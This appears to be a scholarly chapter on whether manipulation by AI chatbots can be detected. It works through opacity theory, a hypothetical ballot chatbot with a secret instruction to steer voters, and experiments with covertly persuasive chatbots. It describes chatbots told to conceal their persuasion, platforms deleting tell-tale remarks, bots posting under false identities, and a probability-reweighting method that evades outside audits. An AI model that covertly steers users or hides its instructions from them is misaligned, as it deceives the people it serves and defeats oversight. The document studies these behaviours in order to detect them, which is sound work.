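A system is opaque to a person when that person lacks access to facts about how or why it produced its output. The best-known definition comes from Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, roughly the parts that matter for knowing whether to trust the result. A process is *essentially* opaque to people if human nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. Which elements matter can vary from person to person. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need to see a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

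On this definition, a system prompt is opaque to a user who cannot see it but not to the person who wrote it, and it stops being opaque to the user if someone leaks it. The definition also makes transparency very hard to achieve, since hardly anyone knows everything relevant about a complicated process. It is more useful to ask about one fact at a time and to treat opacity as a matter of degree. Claus Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

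Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that "opacity" can refer either to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people trying to understand it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from those people's limitations at all. That may be right, but opacity relative to people is the useful sense here, because manipulation has to be detected by a particular person with particular evidence.

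In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments keep secrets, most people lack the expertise to read code, and the calculations are too complex for human reasoning to follow. A leak or a court order can end the secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a jury's lack of training, but these remedies would not help much with the complexity.

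In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or ignorance and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how its code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including what data went in. Having one kind does not guarantee having another. For example, some American courts use programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Someone could understand such a program's rules and code perfectly and still not discover that the arrest records it uses reflect racially skewed policing.

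An engineer with a complete copy of a language model could in principle trace every calculation behind a reply and still not understand why the model produced it. But a clerk with no technical training might find a conversation log that includes the system prompt. The log would record only part of what happened on one run, but it could be enough to expose a campaign's plan.

### What people may be unable to see

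Someone reading a political message may not know whether a person or a program wrote it, or who paid for it. The sender knows, and the platform that carried it may know, but a journalist who has only the text may have to guess.

Users usually can't see a chatbot's instructions either, and these may come from several parties. The model's developer sets basic rules, and a company that builds a product on the model adds its own. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls the result a "prompt stack" and points out that the parties cannot fully see one another's instructions. So even the company running a chatbot may not know everything that shapes its answers. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most system prompts are unpublished and that most platforms tell their models to conceal them. Companies have some legitimate reasons for this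 secrecy, such as making safety rules harder to get round.

Some companies publish their prompts, but a published prompt may not be the one behind a given answer. xAI added and removed instructions for its chatbot Grok several times in one week of July 2025. Anthropic places a public instruction to be even-handed before every conversation on its Claude website. According to *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Anthropic does not add this instruction when other companies' software sends requests directly to the model. Someone who read the public instruction and then used Claude through another company's app could therefore be wrong about which instructions applied.

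The developer is often the only party that knows which texts it used for training and which answers it rewarded. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) reports that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can run it, but the weights don't come with an account of what the developer rewarded. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranks three developers that publish weights, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, in the bottom half.

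Developers can record and study the computation inside their large models, and outsiders can too if the weights are public, but nobody fully understands it. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something that shaped the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to answer political questions under an assigned identity, such as a Democrat. The model's written reasoning mentioned the identity between 18% and 89% of the time. When the researchers also told the model to keep the identity secret, its reasoning never mentioned it.

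Finally, users cannot see what a chatbot tells other people. A campaign poster shows everyone the same words, but a chatbot could tell one voter the opposite of what it tells her neighbour, and neither would know. The operator may have records of both conversations, but outsiders normally don't. Chatbots do give different people different political answers. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a study of six AI systems, Grok accommodated users who had revealed they were conservative, but gave centrist answers to liberals.

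### Opacity is not hidden influence

Carroll and colleagues write that many AI systems may already count as covert because we understand so little about how they work and influence us. They suggest that researchers could use people's lack of understanding as a rough measure of covertness. This is close to the first step of a tempting argument, which is that nobody understands how these systems work, so their influence is hidden, so they manipulate us.

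But few people who use a pocket calculator could explain how its circuits multiply, and it doesn't manipulate them when it shows that 17 times 24 is 408. Suppose a bank designs its online loan calculator to leave out a fee, so that its loans look cheaper than a rival's. Customers understand this calculator's circuits no less than the pocket calculator's, but the bank has arranged the result to suit itself, and a customer who knew this would add the fee back in.

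We are just as ignorant about people. A patient doesn't know what goes on in her doctor's brain when he recommends an operation, but nobody thinks this makes his advice manipulative. If not knowing the mechanism were enough to make an output manipulative, everything a language model produced would count as manipulation, including a correct answer about the boiling point of water.

Klenk therefore asks defenders of the hidden-influence account to specify what must be hidden. It could be the influencer's intended outcome, the psychological mechanism by which the influence is supposed to work, or the process that produced the message. Only the process has much to do with the inner workings of AI, and it is the least plausible candidate. The psychological mechanism is in the target's mind, so a voter who knows nothing about neural networks may still see that a chatbot is playing on her fear of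 crime.

The account is probably most defensible if it requires the influencer to hide something the target would allow for if she knew about it. This fits Susser and colleagues' idea that people can correct for influences they notice. A secret instruction to favour one side meets this condition, but the number of layers in the network does not, because learning that number would not change anyone's mind about a tax.

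Influence can also be hidden when the system is not opaque. Suppose an operator publishes its system prompt on a page that users could reach in two clicks, but none of them ever looks. An investigator could easily find the prompt, yet it could still influence users who didn't know it was there.

### Five true objections

Suppose a city is about to vote on Measure 12, a small sales tax to pay for buses. A group that opposes it runs a chatbot called City Ballot Guide. The system prompt tells the chatbot to lower support for the measure without revealing that aim. Priya, who is undecided, asks what she should know about Measure 12, and the chatbot gives her five objections:

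- The tax takes a larger share of income from poorer households.
- It has no end date.
- The city finished its last bus project two years late.
- The council may spend up to a tenth of the money on roads.
- The next town has no such tax, so some people may shop there instead.

All five are true. The chatbot doesn't mention that the city will close three bus routes if the measure fails. Priya decides to vote no.

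Her brother asks an ordinary assistant for the five strongest objections to Measure 12. The assistant has no instructions about the measure and gives him the same five sentences.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a real system similar to the City Ballot Guide. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant. For some of these people, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally and at most once in a relevant conversation. A second model judged whether each remark looked natural or forced. If a forced remark came in the closing paragraph, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. The effect on opinion was very small, but the experiment shows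 how an operator can remove the clumsiest signs of its instructions.

Some steering is careless enough that users notice it without seeing the system prompt. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. The City Ballot Guide, by contrast, discusses Measure 12 only with people who ask about it, so nothing seems out of place.

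### The argument from opacity

The argument that AI makes manipulation harder to detect goes roughly like this:

1. To call an influence manipulative, an observer must know certain facts about it.
2. If the influence comes from an AI system, learning those facts requires access to the system's instructions, training or internal computation.
3. Opacity denies observers that access.
4. Nothing they can observe from outside is an adequate substitute.
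5. If the influence comes from a person, observers can usually learn the corresponding facts.

People often leave out the last premise. Without it, the argument shows only that manipulation by AI is hard to detect, and manipulation by a devious person may be hard to detect too.

The first premise is fairly safe, but the accounts of manipulation disagree about which facts an observer needs. For Priya's conversation, they are roughly these:

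| Account | What an observer has to find out | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Literal bypassing | Whether Priya's reasoning played any part in her decision | Her own psychology, not the system |
| Hidden influence | What she didn't notice and couldn't easily have noticed, and whether someone hid it on purpose | Secrecy about the instructions and about who runs the chatbot |
| Trickery | Whether someone was trying to give her a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention | Secrecy about the instructions, and the operator's private intentions |
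| Pressure | Whether the chatbot wore her down or made it unpleasant to disagree | Very little, for anyone who has the conversation |
| Recklessness | Whether the operator wanted her vote and took no care over how it got it | Secrecy about the operator's instructions and tests |
| Indifference | Why the chatbot gave these objections and not a fuller answer | Secrecy about instructions and training, and the complexity of the model |
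| Effects under semi-ideal conditions | How she would want to vote after studying the public evidence | Nothing in the system, though the research is slow and costly |

### Accounts that don't need access

The second premise is false for some of these accounts. Anyone who reads the conversation can see that the City Ballot Guide did not nag Priya or threaten her with disapproval. On Tarsney's account, the main question is whether she would still endorse voting no after studying the public evidence, including the threat to the three bus routes, and the system prompt is irrelevant to that question.

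Even on this account, opacity becomes a problem again if we want to judge the chatbot's effect on the whole election. We would need to know what it told everybody else, and the group can keep that secret.

The words alone don't show whether a message is manipulative on the trickery and indifference accounts. Klenk gives the example of the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a manipulative guilt trip or an innocent conversation. He thinks we probably can't classify it reliably without considering why someone said it. Priya and her brother read the same five sentences. If the group meant the objections to distract her from the bus routes, it was manipulating her on Noggle's account. Nobody was trying to distract her brother, who got the one-sided list he asked for.

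### Secrecy and complexity

The third premise is true of Priya but not of the group that wrote the instruction. An investigator could get that instruction from a disgruntled employee or through a court, and would then have the most important fact in the case, in one sentence of plain English, without needing to understand the neural network. The obstacle is ordinary secrecy, much like the secrecy around a campaign's internal memos.

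But the instruction alone would not show that it changed what Priya read. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve. A model may follow an instruction only partly or not at all. The City Ballot Guide might also have given Priya the same five objections without any instruction, perhaps because the local news had covered them widely. The group would still have been *trying* to manipulate her, but to show that its instruction had an effect, the investigator would need evidence of how the chatbot would have answered without it.

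Complexity is a bigger problem when there was no instruction. Suppose an ordinary assistant slants its answers against new taxes because the people who rated its answers during training happened to prefer such answers. Nobody was trying to mislead anyone, so on the trickery account there is no manipulation to detect. On the indifference account there may be some, but the evidence would be in the training records and the network. Even the developer might not be able to say why the assistant gave a particular answer.

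Definitions of intent for machines don't remove this difficulty. Carroll and colleagues describe one by Henry Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Checking the third condition requires knowing what the system in some sense predicts, and there is no easy way to determine this for a language model. The second condition can also rule out intent too easily. An assistant that cannot observe whether it has changed anyone's mind could not intend to do so under this definition, however slanted its answers were.

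### Running the conversation again

The fourth premise does not account for the fact that investigators can rerun a model with one thing changed, which they can't do with a person. Nobody could erase Iago's memory of the events and replay them to see whether he would still accuse Desdemona if Othello had promoted him. But an investigator can ask the City Ballot Guide two hundred times about Measure 12, the bus tax, and two hundred times about a similar tax for libraries. If it mentions benefits of the library tax in 190 answers and benefits of the bus tax in only four, chance is not a plausible explanation.

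She can also vary who the user appears to be. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. If the operator cooperates, she can delete the secret instruction and ask again, which is the most direct way to find out what effect the instruction had.

Reruns even provide some evidence about purpose. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system's behaviour would seem to result from planning if it adapts in ways that preserve or increase the system's influence on someone. Suppose a scripted voter tells the City Ballot Guide that she doesn't mind the cost, and it switches to the late bus project. When she dismisses that too, it switches to the roads, and each time it comes back to voting no. Simply informing her would not require this persistence.

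Klenk proposes a related test for indifference. Investigators could compare what a system said with what it would have said if the aim had been to reveal reasons to the user, and treat a difference as a sign of manipulation. They could approximate this by asking the same model to help an undecided voter weigh up Measure 12 and checking whether its answer mentions the bus routes. However, the comparison depends on the investigators' own view of what a helpful answer is. It would also have to account for the request, since a balanced answer would differ from the list Priya's brother received simply because he had asked for objections.

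*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) shows mathematically that reruns can reveal a slant without revealing where it came from. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an operator can change those probabilities before the program chooses a word. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to a word that would introduce a benefit of the tax and 0.2 to one that would introduce an objection. An operator who prefers 0.4 and 0.6 can get them by multiplying the first probability by 0.5 and the second by 3.

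In general, an operator can change a word's probability from *P* to *Q* by multiplying it by *Q*/*P*. This works for any set of target probabilities, as long as the model gives some chance to every word the operator wants to be possible. A developer could also train a model to give 0.4 and 0.6 from the start. If the two systems always give the same probabilities, their answers will follow the same pattern however many questions anyone asks. An investigator who sees only the answers therefore cannot tell whether an operator interfered or the model was trained that way. Camargo says the investigator would need further evidence, such as access to the system's internals or a trusted copy of the original model for comparison.

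How much this matters depends on the account of manipulation. Both systems have the same effects on voters, so Tarsney's account gives no reason to treat them differently. On the trickery account the difference is crucial, because one system may be carrying out someone's plan to mislead voters, while the other may be the result of an accident in training.

In practice, an investigator may also be testing a newer version than the one Priya used, or may never think to change the feature that matters. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) points out that hidden patterns of influence vary with context, which makes them hard to detect reliably. If the group had told its chatbot to attack Measure 12 only when a user mentioned owning a car, two hundred questions from someone who never mentioned a car would not reveal this.

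### Other minds are opaque too

Defenders of the fifth premise have to explain why people are easier to read than machines, since we can't look inside a campaign manager's head and a brain is no easier to interpret than a neural network. Tarsney agrees that it can be hard to know what other people, or even we ourselves, really believe and intend. But he thinks we have some advantages with people, none of which were developed for dealing with AI. We seem to be born with some ability to understand other minds, we can draw on our own experience, and we inherit thousands of years of shared knowledge about how people behave.

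These advantages are real, though they didn't help Othello see through Iago. If a canvasser came to Priya's door with five objections to Measure 12, she might notice his badge, ask who had sent him, and see whether he looked uncomfortable. With the City Ballot Guide, she sees only a neutral name and some polite paragraphs. If she asks why it mentioned only objections, the answer comes from the same program, under the same secret instruction.

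A secret is also easier to keep when fewer people know it. To have five hundred canvassers pose as neutral advisers, the group would probably have to tell most of them about the plan, and any of them could talk to a reporter. With an AI system, one person can write a system prompt that tells it to play the same role.

Investigators, though, can find a chatbot easier to examine than the canvassers. The canvassers' conversations leave no record unless somebody writes them down, whereas the chatbot's operator may have a log of every word. A canvasser asked to repeat his speech for investigators will also probably behave better than he usually does. Tarsney quotes a suggestion by Owain Evans and colleagues that checking whether AI systems meet high standards could cost much less than checking people, because we could monitor the systems more effectively and automate the work.

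### Who is worse off

The argument from opacity largely succeeds for an ordinary user on the accounts that depend on someone's purpose or reason for choosing a method. Priya cannot see the instruction, is unlikely to run two hundred tests, and lacks most of the clues a canvasser would have given her. On the pressure account she is at no particular disadvantage, because she can tell whether the chatbot is wearing her down. On Tarsney's account, opacity leaves her no worse off than an anonymous leaflet would. With either the chatbot or the leaflet, she can find out more about Measure 12 elsewhere if it occurs to her that something may be missing.

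A journalist with no special access could do more by asking the City Ballot Guide about several measures and building a strong case that it is slanted against this one. Building such a case against a canvasser would be much harder. She still could not show that anyone had ordered the slant, so on the trickery account the fourth premise holds for her. Her newspaper would be wise to call the chatbot biased, and not to call it manipulative until she had seen the prompt.

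A court that could demand the system prompt and the logs would often find manipulation easier to detect in a chatbot than in a person, because it could read the instruction and have an expert test the chatbot without it. But if the slant came from training, there might be no instruction to find. Even with every document the developer had, the court could still be unable to tell whether the assistant produced its objections because they helped people understand the tax or because raters liked how they sounded. On the indifference account, the court would then not know whether the assistant had manipulated anyone.

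## Whether people can tell that an AI is steering them

Priya could not see the City Ballot Guide's secret instruction, but she might still have sensed that its answers were slanted. Researchers can test how often people sense this kind of slant by giving a chatbot a hidden aim, having people use it for an ordinary task, and then asking what they noticed. The most detailed experiment of this kind concerns book choices rather than political ones.

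### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book each from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored", so these books were no more likely than the others to suit the reader.

One group used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The other four groups used a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and showed five books at a time. For one of these groups, the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally. For the other three, it had instructions in its system prompt to steer people towards the sponsored book. It did this secretly in one group and openly in another, where participants got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels.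 In the third, it also had instructions to be so subtle that nobody would notice any bias.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
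| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the search engine's ranking had no clear effect. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference with all five models.

Participants could then give up their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. Most people who had chosen to keep their book still chose to keep it after learning how the chatbot had promoted it.

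### What the accuracy score measures

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought had been favoured from a list of all the books they had seen. Their score was the share of their picks that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero. Detection accuracy is the average of these scores. The measure is fairly generous, since someone who saw three sponsored books and picked only one book, correctly, would get full marks.

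The score depends on both noticing that something is wrong and knowing what it is. In the group with secret persuasion, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and on average 80.1% of the picks made by those who noticed were correct. Multiplying these figures gives 17.9%. Most people who failed did not notice any bias, since those who noticed it could usually name a favoured book.

Some reports of bias were probably false alarms. In the search group, 11.7% reported bias, but their picks were correct only 24.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. They may have been reacting to something else, such as results that kept including genres they disliked. In the concealment group, 14.6% reported bias, and Salvi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' rates. But the concealment group's picks were correct 68% of the time, so at least some of them had detected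 real steering.

Participants could have seen signs of persuasion by comparing the chatbot's descriptions of the books. When it persuaded without the extra instruction to be subtle, it wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It also added warnings and reservations to its descriptions of the other books, the tactic most strongly associated with people choosing the sponsored one. But an honest bookseller would also be more enthusiastic about a book that seemed right for the customer. To tell honest enthusiasm from steering, participants would have needed to know which book was sponsored, and that information was hidden.

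### Labels and concealment

The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without a warning and labels and 55.5% with them. This difference could be due to chance, but the true reduction could also be as large as 15 points. Only 39.9% of the participants who received the warning and labels reported bias, which is more surprising because the researchers had told them that the chatbot would promote some of the books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not take them into account when judging the chatbot's recommendations. The wording of the question may also have mattered, because people may not call promotion "bias" when a shop openly admits to it.

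Telling the chatbot to conceal its persuasion cut detection accuracy roughly in half, but it also made the chatbot less persuasive. Ordinary persuasion raised the share of people who picked a sponsored book about 41 points above the 20% expected by chance, while concealed persuasion raised it about 21 points. When concealing its persuasion, the chatbot tied its recommendations to the reader's tastes less often and described the other books more fully. A campaign trying to steer voters would face a similar trade-off between persuading more strongly and avoiding detection. The chatbot was still far more effective than the search engine even when it concealed its persuasion, and the five models date from 2025, so newer ones may lose less persuasiveness when they are subtle.

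### Noticing and resisting

Susser and colleagues assume that people can adjust for influences they know about. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) found that people can notice an influence without resisting it, or resist one they haven't noticed.

The researchers had 150 Americans use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot followed instructions to use a manipulative tactic: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human memories, raising a topic nobody had asked about, or encouraging something harmful. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than another nearby, which it described in a single plain sentence. Participants could click a flag beside any reply they found manipulative.

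Four out of five participants flagged none of the ten replies. Even groups that had read definitions of the tactics beforehand flagged only about 10% of the manipulative replies on average. The tactics were not especially hard to recognise for people looking for them. Two of the researchers, working separately and without seeing the script, each found a tactic in 45 of the 51 scripted replies they checked.

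For some participants, an animated dog beside the chat barked when a separate program detected a manipulative tactic. Those who could simply dismiss the warning followed 53.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations, compared with 71.7% among people without help, and 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50%. Yet they did not flag significantly more replies, and afterwards reported no greater awareness of manipulation. Requiring people to write a response to each warning produced no clear benefit, but each group had only 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest one.

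People also followed advice when they had noticed a tactic. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to have human memories more often than any other tactic, but they accepted 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims. Those who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more replies but followed the chatbot just as often. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Tobias Werner and others, in which shoppers who correctly identified an assistant's steering still often chose the option it promoted.

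People may follow a manipulative chatbot's recommendation for reasons other than the manipulation. If a chatbot gives you an empty compliment and then suggests a sensible museum, you might have gone there without the compliment. Every group in the study saw the manipulative replies, so we can't tell how many people would have accepted the same suggestions from an honest chatbot. The warnings may also have made people more cautious in general. The dog barked about four times per person at replies that were not supposed to contain a tactic, but the compliance figures cover only the steered decisions, so they can't show whether people became more cautious about other suggestions too.

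These findings weaken the assumption that knowing about an influence is enough to correct for it. Some people who see the steering and still pick the promoted hotel may be making an informed choice, as a defender of the hidden-influence account could argue, but others may recognise flattery and still enjoy it enough to go along with it.

### Showing people the tactics

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) gave people much more information during the conversation. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing the person towards high-risk decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, from 0 to 100.

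After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and brought up an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

People without this help moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with it moved only 3.3 points. Those with the help also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.55 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.30. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their ratings, so their confidence didn't show whether the chatbot had steered them.

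Many people carried on with the conversation even with the tags in view. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, 28% disputed the substance of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. But participants could have given the chatbot's advice less weight without accusing it of anything.

The warnings showed users the chatbot's own plan, in which it had to choose any tactic and hidden aim before writing each reply. In ordinary use, neither the user nor an independent warning system would have access to such a plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics and aims from the text alone. Two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance.

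It is unclear which part of the information helped. The tags pointed out tactics in text that people could already read, while the explanations also revealed an aim that they could not see. Researchers could test the two separately by showing one group only the tactics and another only the aim. If most of the benefit came from revealing the aim, this would suggest that secrecy about a chatbot's instructions was the main obstacle for users. If pointing out the tactics worked just as well, users would mainly need help judging text they could already read.

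Nobody in the experiment used an honest chatbot with similar warnings, so we don't know how readily people would reject good advice wrongly tagged as manipulative.

### How much of this is due to opacity

In the book experiment, people detected the search engine's undisclosed promotion even less often than the chatbot's (2.9% accuracy compared with 17.9%). Low detection is therefore not unique to AI, although the comparison is limited because the search engine barely affected what people chose and so gave them little to notice.

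A fairer comparison would use a human bookseller who had the same secret instruction as the chatbot and influenced customers about as much. None of these three experiments included a human adviser. They provide good evidence that an AI system can steer many people without their noticing, but not that people would have noticed a human doing the same thing.

The experiments provide more evidence about the effects of reducing opacity. Labelling the sponsored books had little effect on choices, whereas revealing the advice chatbot's tactics and aims greatly reduced its influence, possibly because a sponsored book may still be good, while learning that an adviser wants to push you into risky investments is a strong reason to discount the advice. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, including how much participants were told and how harmful the hidden aim was.

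In both cases, the useful information was about the system's goal, so the obstacle for these users was secrecy rather than the model's complexity.

### The Reddit experiment

A less controlled experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts, without telling users, from November 2024 to March 2025. The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

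*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, notes that experts feared malicious actors could use generative AI to manipulate public opinion. Some comments by the study's own bots were plainly deceptive. The bots claimed to be rape survivors, people who worked with trauma patients, or Black opponents of Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

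The forum's moderators learned about the experiment when the researchers notified them as "part of a disclosure step" (Ho, 2025). By then, the bots had been commenting for about four months on the forum, which was closely moderated and had 3.8 million users. This suggests that people found the bots hard to spot, but it doesn't measure how many had suspicions, because a reader could have suspected a bot without saying so. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported in its headline that the AI posts were three to six times as persuasive as humans. This figure deserves caution because the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

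The researchers hid who was writing and invented life stories that made the arguments more credible. They did not hide the attempt to persuade, which users of this forum expect. Willison notes that humans reviewed the comments before posting them, so people had approved the false identities. This is a fairly clear case of manipulation on the trickery account, and we can tell without examining the model. A person using a false identity could have told the same lies and been equally hard to expose. AI mainly made it easier to produce so many comments under so many names.

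### From books to ballots

A political chatbot will probably be less effective than the one that sold books, because many voters already have firm opinions, while readers choosing among unfamiliar novels have little reason to resist a recommendation. The assistant that Velez and colleagues secretly instructed, for instance, barely changed opinions about basic income. But voters who have barely heard of a small local tax may be easier to persuade, like the book buyers.

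Voters might also be better at detecting bias. People know that politics has opposing sides, and a keen supporter of public transport would probably notice if the City Ballot Guide had listed only objections to the bus tax. But the same alertness could lead people to see bias in an accurate answer they disliked. Such false accusations matter a great deal in politics, and the experiments on books, trips and advice provide much weaker evidence about them than about missed steering.

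In other respects, political steering could be harder to detect. A book buyer can compare the chatbot's five descriptions side by side, but Priya cannot compare the five objections with a fact that the City Ballot Guide left out. A reader may realise by the second chapter that a recommendation was poor. If Measure 12 fails, Priya will never see what the city would have been like had it passed, so she will learn less from experience about whether to trust the chatbot. The listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were also poor at sensing when a persuader's claims were false.

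The exact detection rates are therefore weak evidence about elections. The finding most likely to apply there is that models can follow an instruction to hide their persuasion and still influence people. Salvi and colleagues warn that this ability could be used for political targeting. A direct test could give an AI ballot guide secret instructions to favour an invented measure, oppose it or stay neutral. Researchers could then ask users whether the guide was slanted, and in which direction, to measure how often they missed real steering and how often they saw it in a neutral guide.

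## Whether outside investigators can tell

Outside investigators, such as journalists, academics and regulators, can notice steering that users miss. What they can establish depends on whether they examine a model's words, its answers to repeated questions, its internal computation, or the records of the people behind it.

### Reading the words

The simplest method is to look for manipulative cues, features such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt that researchers count as signs of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers asked each person about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert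 goal, such as turning the person against police use of live facial recognition. In half of these conversations, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative cues. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

A second language model, acting as a judge, then searched the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
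- casting doubt on what other people or institutions say
- making people doubt their own perceptions
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use cues, and in 8.8% when the model had only the goal. In a separate set of simulated conversations, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with 1.9% when the model had instructions only to help the person decide. A hidden goal therefore seems to produce more cues even without instructions to use them.

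More cues did not reliably mean more influence. The table below, calculated from the study's counts, shows the share of people who switched sides among those who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Topic | Model told to use cues | Model given only the goal | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

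The difference between the two versions of the model was statistically significant only for health, though in finance the cues helped strengthen preferences that people already had. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of belief, while maligning a group or casting doubt on other sources was correlated with more. The appeals to guilt may not have caused people to resist, because the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

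Counting cues therefore measures how often a model uses them (its propensity), which is a poor guide to how much it changes what people believe or do (its efficacy). The count is also an imperfect measure of manipulation. Both versions of the model had a goal they did not disclose to the user, and on the hidden-influence account that is a reason to worry about all of these conversations, including the many replies that contained no cue.

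Some cues are also impossible to identify from the words alone. The study counts something as an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates a danger or makes one up. One of its cards mentioned innocent people jailed because of facial recognition. Whether a chatbot would be exaggerating if it made the same point depends on how often this happens, and a judge that sees only the conversation may not have that information.

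### Whether the judges agree

Akbulut and colleagues compared their automated judge with human readers. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time.

Experts also labelled a small number of the hard cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and lay readers. Akbulut and colleagues think this suggests that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than lay readers do. They may be right, though 0.15 is not far above chance.

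In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how strongly models manipulate users, as well as whether they do. They gave 13 models a hidden aim and a description of a user's weaknesses. Each model then held 1,000 short conversations with a user simulated by GPT-4o, on topics such as consumer choices, life plans and public controversies. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including flattery, invented facts and emotional blackmail. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite having similar general ability, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

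Comparing the models is informative because they all faced the same situations, but their scores are hard to interpret. The judge had instructions to count even one extra sympathetic sentence as manipulation if the model had planned it as a tactic, and not to give zeros lightly. The simulated users had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model targeted a weakness. Users resisted much less in conversations with higher manipulation scores (a correlation of −0.89), but the same judge scored both, so the two measures were not independent.

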